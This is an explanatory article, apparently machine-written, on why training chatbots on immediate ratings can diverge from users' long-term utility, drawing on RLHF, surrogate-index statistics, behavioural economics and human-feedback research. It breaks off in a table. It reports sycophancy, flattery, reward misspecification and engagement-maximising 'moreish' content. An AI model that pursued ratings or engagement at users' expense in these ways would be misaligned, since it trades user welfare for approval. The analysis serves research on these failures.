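# Immediate ratings and long-term user utility in training language models over multi-turn interactions

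## A conversation as a sequence of decisions

A language model is a program that produces text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. Much of this further training relies on people who read a reply, or two replies side by side, and give an immediate rating (a score, a thumbs-up or a preference) before anyone knows what the reply will lead to. The model then learns to produce replies that earn high ratings. But advice about a rash, a purchase or a quarrel with a friend helps or harms the user when they act on it, which may be two messages or two months later. User utility is the sum of everything the user gains or loses from a reply onward, including after the conversation ends. Training on immediate ratings helps users only to the extent that the ratings track that sum.

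*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on what people prefer in the moment and giving too little attention to longer-term consequences. It is a perspective paper that gathers other researchers' findings and offers no formal model, so it cannot establish when a reply that pleases the user now will leave them worse off later. That requires a formal description of how a reply affects everything that follows, and the usual tool is the Markov decision process.

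### States, replies and returns

A Markov decision process describes a series of actions in which each action alters the circumstances of the next. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how one state leads to another, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that suits chat. The state is the transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message. The action is the model's reply. The transition is the user's next message, which is added to the transcript to form the new state. Gao and colleagues stress that the transition is random, since one person may respond with thanks and another with a correction, even when the transcript and reply are the same. A policy is the model's rule for choosing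 a reply given the transcript, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible replies.

How much text counts as one action is a convention. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) treats each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action. That also works, but each step is then only one token long, and a per-token discount factor gives little indication of how much weight the next turn gets. If each action is a whole reply, each step is one turn.

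The transcript alone, however, leaves out part of the state. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether models track users' changing preferences, gives each simulated user a hidden list of current preferences. The reward for a reply depends on that list, but the model has access only to past conversations. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) treats the same difficulty as a decision under partial observability, in which the system acts on a running estimate of the user's condition. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, also separate the state of the world (what a television on sale can really do) from the user's internal state (what the user believes about it). A full description therefore includes the dialogue, the world and the user's mind, but the model can observe only the dialogue directly. Two people who type identical words with different intentions are in different states, and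 a description based on transcripts alone has to treat the difference between them as chance.

Now for the reward. At each step the user gains or loses some utility, written u(s,a) for reply a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of these amounts:

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies utility once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the present step counts, at γ = 0.9 a benefit ten steps ahead keeps about 35 percent of its weight, and at γ = 1 a benefit next month counts as much as the same benefit now. In this literature, γ can represent either how much the user cares about later outcomes or a setting that an engineer chose for the training algorithm, and the two may differ.

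A definition of total reward must also specify when counting stops. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an absorbing state, which the process enters when the conversation ends and never leaves. If no reward follows that point, the total is adequate for a board game, but for a user it omits the exam, purchase or operation that the conversation was about. Liang and colleagues instead measure utility from the end of the conversation, while the user acts, over a period long enough for the outcomes to arrive. User utility in the broad sense includes both the conversation and its aftermath.

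*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) defines three quantities that summarise future reward in the undiscounted case. The discounted versions differ only by the factor γ.

- V(s), the state value, is the return to expect from state s if the model follows its policy from there on.
- Q(s,a), the action value, is the return to expect if the model gives reply a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
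- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better reply a does than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If the policy is the best possible one, this becomes the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best reply and negative for every worse one.

Q and V fit together in a single line:

Q(s,a) = u(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the ways the user and the world might respond. The first term is the reply's immediate value. The second term is the later part, the user utility that arrives after the rating. V depends on the policy, so the later part of a clarifying question's value is large only if the model makes good use of the answer.

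### Guess or ask

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a query about "football", which names different sports in different countries. GPT-4 and Gemini, two leading models at the time, each assumed one sport and answered, when they could have asked which sport the user meant.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. A user makes a request with two equally likely meanings, and the model can either guess which one the user meant or ask. If it guesses, the user immediately gets an answer that looks complete, which is worth 0.6. The guess is right half the time, which adds 1, and wrong half the time, which subtracts 1. If the model asks, the user gets only a sensible question in the first turn, which is worth 0.2. The user then explains, and the model's next answer is right with probability 0.9,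 which adds 1, and wrong with probability 0.1, which subtracts 1.

The expected later reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for guessing and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for asking, before discounting. So guessing has an action value of 0.6 whatever the discount factor γ, and asking has 0.2 + 0.8γ.

| Reply | Utility now | Expected utility next | Total, γ = 0 | Total, γ = 0.5 | Total, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
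| Ask | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With γ = 1, the total is 0.6 for guessing and 1.0 for asking, so guessing is worse overall even though its immediate reward is higher. Asking has the higher total only when γ exceeds 0.5. The optimal advantages also switch, from 0 for guessing and −0.4 for asking at γ = 0 to −0.4 for guessing and 0 for asking at γ = 1.

Asking a question is not always better than guessing. If the model handled the user's explanation poorly and got the answer right only 70 percent of the time, asking would be worth 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the same as guessing. If nine users in ten meant the same sport, guessing that sport would be worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and asking would be worse. Zhang and colleagues guard against needless questions by breaking ties in favour of the direct answer. Still, ambiguity is common. Of the 1,960 search questions on which they tested their models, 1,172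 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each, so a guess may be right less than half the time.

The totals are averages, and comparing single conversations can give the opposite ranking. A lucky guess ends at 1.6, which is more than asking a question can achieve, and an unlucky guess (−0.4) still beats a question that goes wrong (−0.8). If a rater compares one random finished conversation of each kind and always prefers the higher total, guessing wins 55 percent of the comparisons despite its lower average. Pairwise comparisons don't record how much better one conversation is than the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this loss of intensity among their drawbacks, and here it is enough by itself to rank guessing above asking.

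### Where the rating enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn such judgements into a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies as people would. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model so that its replies earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. People don't rate replies during this last step, so the reward model's score stands in for the opinion of someone who has just read the reply.

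In most such training, the algorithm's horizon is a single turn. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, describe the dominant form of RLHF as a turn-level objective, even though a dialogue is a sequence of decisions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also uses single turns in its main experiments, where the policy writes one response to a conversation history from a dataset and that response is scored. Gao and colleagues explain that developers handle longer dialogues by treating everything before the last reply as context and optimising only that reply. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ to 0 in the training algorithm.

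A one-turn algorithm need not produce a short-sighted model if the rater correctly accounts for how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. Each reply's score would then equal Q(s,a), so choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn would be optimal. In the example, such a rater would give the guess 0.6 and the question 1.0.

If we assume for simplicity that the immediate rating, r(s,a), is on the same scale as utility, the gap between them is Q(s,a) − r(s,a). When the rating perfectly measures the present turn alone, this gap is exactly the later part. Training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring reply, so a gap that is the same for every reply in a given state doesn't change which reply it favours. Training favours the wrong reply when the lower-rated reply's gap is larger by more than the difference in ratings. In the example, the question is 0.4 worse on the present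 turn and 0.8γ better on the later part, so it is the better reply when γ > 0.5, as before.

This is a case of reward misspecification, in which a policy can score higher on the reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. If r equals u, a policy that always guesses gets the best possible average rating on these requests but lowers each user's expected utility by 0.4 at γ = 1. Collecting more ratings would not help, since the raters in this case make no mistakes about what they are rating. Adding up the ratings over a whole conversation would not necessarily solve the problem either. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model may draft an introduction and then a conclusion that are each helpful by themselves but leave the user with an incoherent article.

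A rating can miss the later part of a conversation because the rater doesn't consider it. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual labelling task, in which annotators see a conversation and rank candidates for the next reply but can't find out how the user would have responded. A clarifying question therefore looks incomplete beside a confident answer. They speculate that this is why commercial chatbots so readily presume what users mean instead of asking.

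A rater may also think ahead but forecast wrongly. Liang and colleagues are concerned with forecasts that the reply itself has distorted, as when a shopper gives a chatbot the top rating for finding a television with a certain feature, and the television turns out to lack it. Lengthening the rater's horizon does not prevent this error, because the shopper was already thinking about the future but relying on false information.

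The reply may also change the person who judges, because s′ includes the user's mind. Denton and colleagues collect evidence that sustained chatbot use can affect people's skills, tolerance for disagreement and trust in their own judgement, though they note that training on immediate preferences is not the only cause. If someone comes to like being agreed with because a chatbot has agreed with them for months, their later ratings may be sincere and their forecasts accurate, but it is still unclear whether their earlier or later self should determine the values of u.

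## What a rating records and what it leaves out

Trials of cancer drugs often measure whether tumours shrink, because comparing survival would take years. Tumour shrinkage is then a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for a later outcome. Training on immediate ratings treats the rating as a surrogate for user utility. Statisticians have worked out the conditions a surrogate must meet to be a valid substitute.

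### The surrogate condition

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, take the central condition from the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who proposed it in 1989. Suppose people receive one of two treatments, W, and researchers want to know the effect on a distant outcome, Y. The researchers have a short-term measure, S, and some background facts about each person, X. The measure is a valid surrogate if, among people with the same S and X, treatment and outcome are independent:

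W ⊥ Y | S, X

A short-term result meets the condition for a surrogate if, once you know someone's background and short-term result, learning which treatment they had doesn't change your forecast of their long-term outcome. Test scores may fail this condition when used to estimate the effect of small classes on adult earnings, because small classes may also build non-cognitive skills that the tests don't fully measure.

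For a chatbot, the treatment is the reply a, the background is the conversation state s, the short-term measure is the rating r, and the outcome is the later part of user utility, L. The condition then implies that two replies with the same rating in the same state have the same later part on average:

E[L | r, s, a] = E[L | r, s]

The guess-or-ask example violates this. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of guesses and 20 percent of clarifying questions. They don't yet know whether a guess is right, so the thumbs-up carries no information about that. The expected later part is 0 after a guess and 0.8 after a question, with or without a thumbs-up, so two replies with the same rating can have very different consequences.

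(The ratings have to vary for this comparison to make sense. If every guess scored exactly 0.6 and every question exactly 0.2, no guess and question would ever share a rating. Athey and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that each value of the surrogate can occur under both treatments.)

A developer might try to fix the problem by estimating the long-term outcome that a thumbs-up predicts. The surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome given the short-term measures and a person's background. Researchers estimate it from older records that include both the short-term measures and the outcome, then apply it to a new experiment whose outcomes haven't arrived. The average effect on the index equals the average effect on the outcome if the surrogate condition and two further assumptions hold. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same background, and the relation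 between surrogate and outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

The method worked well in a job-training experiment in California, where six quarters of data were enough to estimate effects on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the long-term data.

In the guess-or-ask example it doesn't. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 old conversations, 900 where the model guessed and 100 where it asked. The guesses received 540 thumbs-ups and the questions 20. The later part averages about 0.03 (16/560) after a thumbs-up and about 0.15 (64/440) without one. Users who gave no thumbs-up did slightly better because more of them had been asked a question. With these averages, the developer can predict the later part of each kind of reply from its thumbs-ups.

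| | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Utility now | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Later part, predicted from thumbs-ups | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Later part, true average | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total with the prediction, γ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| True total, γ = 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The prediction has the right sign, but the predicted later advantage of asking is about 0.05, while the true figure is 0.8. The developer would still train the model to guess. More conversations of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be far too low.

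The condition would hold if the developer also knew whether the final answer matched what the user meant, because that would determine whether the later part was 1 or −1, regardless of whether the model had asked first. Athey and colleagues point out that several short-term measures together are more likely to satisfy the condition than one alone. In their example, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases. If a company then switches to clickbait, clicks rise without any new interest in the product, so a forecast that also uses time spent on the seller's website would probably be less biased than one that uses clicks alone.

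The condition can fail in two ways. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as when a clarifying question draws out information that improves the next answer. Or something unobserved may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, an experienced user may give more thumbs-ups and also make better use of advice. High ratings would then correlate with good outcomes in the data, even though making replies more likeable would not improve anyone's outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme result of such confounding, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

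Developers can't detect these failures from ratings alone. Athey and colleagues show that the surrogate condition can't be tested when one dataset contains treatments and surrogates and another contains surrogates and outcomes. Testing it requires a record of the reply, the rating and the outcome for the same people, but a chat log usually ends before the outcome occurs.

Companies often use a simpler method than a surrogate index. They estimate the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls the short-run effect used this way an "autosurrogate". Training directly on ratings similarly assumes that short-term results indicate long-term ones, and it also assumes that ratings reflect utility. The first assumption can fail even when the short-term and long-term measures are both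 revenue. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a targeting policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo, although surrogate-index estimates made after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. This evidence comes from customers' spending, so it can't show how well chatbot ratings perform.

### Who rates, and when

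*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used judgements from both annotators and ordinary users. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Some worked from finished transcripts, while others chatted with the character and judged each turn as it came. Users could react to messages with a thumbs-up or another emoji when they chose to.

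Nie and colleagues trained models to predict these user reactions and found that users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying reply and gave it to the concrete answer that came later. As a result, the models favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions.

Part of the cause is that each reply in the training data counted as 1 if the user gave it a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. If the model asked a question and the user answered without rating it, the question got a 0. All the approval went to the final answer, even though the question may have made that answer possible.

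Unlike the annotators Zhang and colleagues describe, Meta's users were in the conversation themselves, but they still often left the questions unrated. Nie and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and a missing thumbs-up is weak evidence of dislike because people have little reason to rate a question before they have answered it.

Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy problem that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT, where the chatbot flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The pattern is also an example of the confounding described above, because a helpful conversation can lead to both a friendly farewell and a thumbs-up. Adding a friendly farewell to an unhelpful conversation would make the last message resemble the ones users approved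 of without making the conversation more helpful.

The prediction models also relied on other shortcuts. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation. The models also gave too much weight to signs that the user had been satisfied in earlier turns. Nie and colleagues decided not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept the predictions as additional scores for choosing which candidate replies to include in the training examples.

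Annotators don't have this timing problem, since they judge every reply they are shown, but they often disagree. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training a reward model on such judgements raised its accuracy from about 67 to 71 percent on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed at about 59 or 60 percent on pairs labelled by one randomly chosen annotator. A large dataset tends to average out random disagreement, but not a shared habit such as leaving questions unrated.

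The main reward came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and its scores could also diverge from later behaviour. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7 percent on user traffic, above the 50 to 65 percent typical of successful versions, but only 43.7 percent on conversations from Meta's internal testing.

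Nie and colleagues then compared the new version with the old one in a seven-day randomised test. Engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, rose by 0.05 percent, but engagement depth, the amount of use among people who used them at all, fell by 2.9 percent. They attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that training had pushed the model towards replies that its reward model could not score reliably. Afterwards, they aimed to keep win rates below 65 percent.

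Version 12 is only one case, and the comparison uses annotators' preferences, so it does not test users' thumbs-ups. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, so in most releases annotators' preferences between single replies moved in the same direction as engagement over a week. Version 12's failure shows that the two can diverge when training optimizes heavily for the score. The comparability assumption is also most doubtful then, because the model is writing replies unlike those in the old data.

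Engagement also differs from user utility. People may use a chat character more because it helps them or because they find it hard to stop. A drop in depth could even be good for users if they got what they wanted sooner. A seven-day test also can't measure effects in the second month.

### Memory and endings

When someone rates a whole conversation, they have to remember it and reduce it to one judgement. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish utility as people experience it from utility as they remember it. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels at the time. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over an episode, with every moment weighted equally. Remembered utility is the person's judgement of the episode afterwards. They also define decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices.

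What a person chooses can differ sharply from what is good for him in experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock each time, so the next morning he is indifferent between the toasters, and an observer couldn't tell from his choices which one hurts. A user with a normal memory is in a similar position if he never connects a bad outcome with the chatbot's advice.

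People with ordinary memories make more systematic errors. According to the peak-end rule, the remembered utility of an episode is close to the average of its utility at the most intense moment and at the end. Duration neglect is the related finding that an episode's length has little or no independent effect on its remembered utility.

In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people judged how unpleasant another person's experience was from discomfort ratings that the person had supposedly given every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15), but it seems better because the average of its highest and last ratings is lower (6 versus 8).

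In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The shorter trial involved less pain, but 22 of the 32 students (69 percent) chose to repeat the longer one.

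The preference for the longer trial depended on whether discomfort eased at the end. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose the longer trial and six the shorter. In a replication without the moment-by-moment discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so reporting discomfort had not produced the result.

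A hospital study that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe found the same pattern in colonoscopy patients. Their overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak and final pain, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, even though length varied a great deal.

These experiments involved films, cold water and medical procedures, so applying their results to chatbot ratings is an extrapolation. If the peak-end rule carries over, a tedious half-hour that ends with a gracious apology could earn a better rating than ten tedious minutes without one. The rule may not carry over, because users can reread the transcript and many use a chatbot for the result rather than the experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin restrict their standard to outcomes for which experienced utility is the relevant criterion, which would fit a chat for company better than a request for tax advice.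 The 1993 paper adds that duration may count when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expected.

Meta's observation about friendly endings is about when users press the button. It may resemble the peak-end rule, but that rule is about how people weigh an experience after it is over. A thumbs-up on a farewell could come from either effect, and the reaction data can't separate them.

Rating each reply as it arrives would avoid much of the memory distortion that comes with waiting until the end of the conversation, but the rater would know less about what the reply leads to.

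### Present bias and impulsive use

People can also prefer an immediate benefit that they would reject if they were planning ahead. Economists call this present bias. The usual formula, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting and associated with David Laibson's work in 1997, adds one number to the discounted return:

u₀ + β(γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …)

The new number, β, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight of all utility after the present. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary discounted return. At β = 0.5 a person gives all future utility half the weight it would have under ordinary discounting, but the relative weights of future dates stay the same.

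Suppose a student has homework on Monday night and an exam later. A chatbot can write out the solution, which gives the student a utility of 2 on Monday and 0 at the exam, or it can give hints, which give −1 on Monday because of the effort and 5 at the exam. These numbers are invented. Let γ = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Reply | Monday | Exam | Value as judged on Monday | Value as judged on Sunday | Total utility |
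|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hints | −1 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

On Sunday, both Monday and the exam are in the future, so the student halves the value of both and prefers hints. On Monday, the student halves only the exam's value and prefers the solution. Ordinary discounting can't produce this switch. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and the exam counted as one step after Monday, the student would prefer the solution on both days.

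A thumbs-up on Monday would therefore train the model to write out solutions, but if asked on Sunday how they would like the chatbot to behave, the student would choose hints. The student has the facts right on both days, and knows on Monday that the solution will leave them less prepared.

This applies a theory about choices to ratings, and people may not weigh consequences the same way when they rate a reply. Present bias is also more likely to affect users' own ratings than those of paid annotators, who don't have to do the homework or sit the exam.

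Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a similar conflict can mislead a media platform. In their model, the platform tries to make users as well off as possible but can observe only their behaviour. They model each user as having an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

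The user consumes one item after another. Each item is worth v̄ on average to system 2 while system 2 is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of doing something else with that time. After any item, system 1 automatically continues to the next with probability p, regardless of what system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". System 2 anticipates all this when deciding whether to open the platform.

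A visit has two phases. The user first consumes items that system 2 wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, with a net gain of v̄ − W each. Then system 1 may keep the user there for a further p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. For a user who visits at all, the expected session length T and net utility S are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

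If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table uses v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Longest visits through moreishness | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

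In this example, two kinds of content both produce visits of ten items, but one gives the user a net utility of 10 and the other gives zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. If the content is made slightly more moreish than that, the user quits, so a platform that kept raising moreishness would record steady growth in engagement and then a sudden collapse.

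Engagement is sometimes a good guide to utility in this model. When interest lasts longer and nothing else changes, the two rise together. When moreish content is also more valuable, they may rise together for a while before utility starts to fall. The platform can't tell from session length alone which case applies.

The model measures utility by system 2's preferences and assigns no value to the items that system 1 keeps consuming, so someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment counts for something would calculate a smaller loss. The model also describes feeds of posts and videos, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not test it on chatbot ratings. A chatbot user has to write a message to continue, which may give system 2 more chances to stop than a feed that plays the next video automatically.

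The closest signal in Meta's data is whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Nie and colleagues considered continuation a sign of engaging and satisfactory content. On Kleinberg and colleagues' account, the user could equally have continued on impulse, as people do when they eat another potato chip. Meta's depth measure averages only over people who used the characters during the test, so someone who quit for the whole week would lower breadth but be left out of depth.

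## Treating each turn's rating as the whole reward

A training algorithm can reward each reply for its own rating alone, or also for the ratings that follow later in the conversation. Standard RLHF uses only the reply's own rating, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

Engineers call a task of this form a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull of the lever doesn't affect the next. Knox and colleagues list ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 among the systems trained this way. They call the choice unexplained, because designers of tasks with many steps normally intend rewards to add up across steps.

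Here, γ applies between turns. Developers often treat writing a reply, token by token, as a second decision problem inside the first. Knox and colleagues describe the version from OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which the algorithm gives zero reward for every token until the last, then the reward model's score for the whole reply. A token-level discount factor of 1 would carry that score back to the reply's earlier tokens, but the user says nothing between tokens, so the algorithm's horizon would still end with the reply.

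Setting γ to 0 does no harm if raters already take later turns into account. Long before chatbots were common, researchers who taught robots and game-playing programs argued that human trainers do this.

### Trainers who look ahead

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person teaches a program by watching it act and signaling approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict this feedback for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval (greedy choice).

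They made the program greedy because the trainer had already judged how much credit each move deserved. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a game has to be divided among all the moves that led to it. An attentive trainer can judge each move within moments of seeing it, with its long-term effects in mind. The feedback then serves as a label for the move, and the program only has to learn to predict that label.

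Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, later described this as setting the discount factor, γ, to 0, and tested other values. They used feedback models learned from 19 people who had each trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it reached the top of one. Each model's predicted feedback served as the reward for a new learner, with γ ranging from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top before time ran out with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 it failed with 18. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

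The likely cause is that people praise more than they criticise. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in total. If the car can repeat some movement that earns net praise, then at γ = 1 it earns more reward by repeating the movement forever than by reaching the goal, where the praise stops. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and the five cars they watched were going round in circles. They caution that the 19 people had trained a greedy program and may have adapted their feedback to it.

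Human feedback can sometimes work with a longer horizon. Knox and Stone (2014) found that programs could learn from it while taking future feedback into account, once the tasks no longer had an end at which praise stopped.

Adding up ratings can also count the future twice. In the guess-or-ask example, suppose the model uses the user's explanation correctly 65 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 0.2 now and 0.3 later, while guessing is still worth 0.6. A rater who looks ahead accurately gives the question 0.5 and the guess 0.6, so greedy choice correctly favours guessing. But an algorithm that adds the ratings of both turns also counts the 0.3 for the answer that follows the question. This raises the total for asking to 0.8, so the algorithm trains the model to ask when it should guess.

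### Feedback that depends on the learner

The TAMER argument treats feedback as a fixed judgement of an action, though Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw one of these behaviours for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step, given on a scale from −50 to 50.

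| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded a step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage under the learner's current policy π, written A^π. The advantage is positive for any action better than what the learner usually does, even if a still better action exists. It shrinks to zero as the learner adopts the action, because V^π(s) approaches Q^π(s,a). That would explain why trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, although fatigue may also contribute.

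The dog experiment fits this model only in part. When a dog that has always taken the detour takes it again, the advantage should be about zero, but the dog's average feedback was clearly negative. Participants knew the dog was supposed to be fast and may have also compared it with an ideal dog. That comparison alone can't explain the results, because the optimal advantage is never positive and the previously bad dog got praise.

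If feedback does equal A^π, there is a second justification for using each rating by itself. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm shifts the policy towards an action in proportion to the feedback on it. When the feedback equals A^π (or Q^π), these updates move the policy towards higher discounted return over the whole task until it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

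The guarantee requires feedback on the learner's current policy. To give exactly that, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice, the trainer estimates the policy by watching what the learner does. RLHF departs further from this requirement when developers collect ratings in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes. A user may give a thumbs-up to a clumsy question from a weak model because it is better than usual, and that thumbs-up stays in the data after the model has improved.

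Comparing two replies to the same message removes part of this problem. Both replies start from the same state, so V^π(s) cancels:

A^π(s,a) − A^π(s,b) = Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,b)

The rater's general expectations of the model then don't matter. But Q^π still depends on what the model would do in later turns, so a comparison can also go out of date.

### Partial return and regret

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs an assumption about how people make them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) contrast the usual assumption with their own in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Both assumptions describe how a rater compares two segments, or stretches of behaviour. A segment σ may be three moves in a game or a single reply in a chat.

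Under the usual model, people compare partial returns. The partial return Σr(σ) is the reward collected within the segment, with nothing added for what follows. The probability that someone prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is:

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts a difference x into a probability. Equal partial returns give 50 percent, and the probability approaches 100 percent as σ₁'s partial return increases relative to the other's.

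The alternative is that people compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret(σ) = Σ[V\*(s,a's state) − Q\*(s,a)] = −ΣA\*(s,a)

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The sums are over the steps in the segment, and the star marks values under the optimal policy. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.

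Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash and only scrapes the wall. Only the scrape has incurred a penalty, so the first clip has the higher partial return, though most people would presumably prefer the second. In a deterministic environment, regret equals V\* at the start of the segment, minus the partial return, minus V\* at its end, so it reflects that the first car is about to crash and the second is now safe.

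When chance affects the outcome, regret measures a decision by its expected result. Someone comparing partial returns may prefer buying a lottery ticket because that ticket happened to win, but someone comparing regret would consider the purchase a mistake whether or not the ticket won.

For a single reply, the two models can make opposite predictions. In the guess-or-ask example with γ = 1, and with the model using the user's explanation correctly 90 percent of the time, they give:

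| What the rater compares | Guess | Ask | Chance of preferring the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40% |
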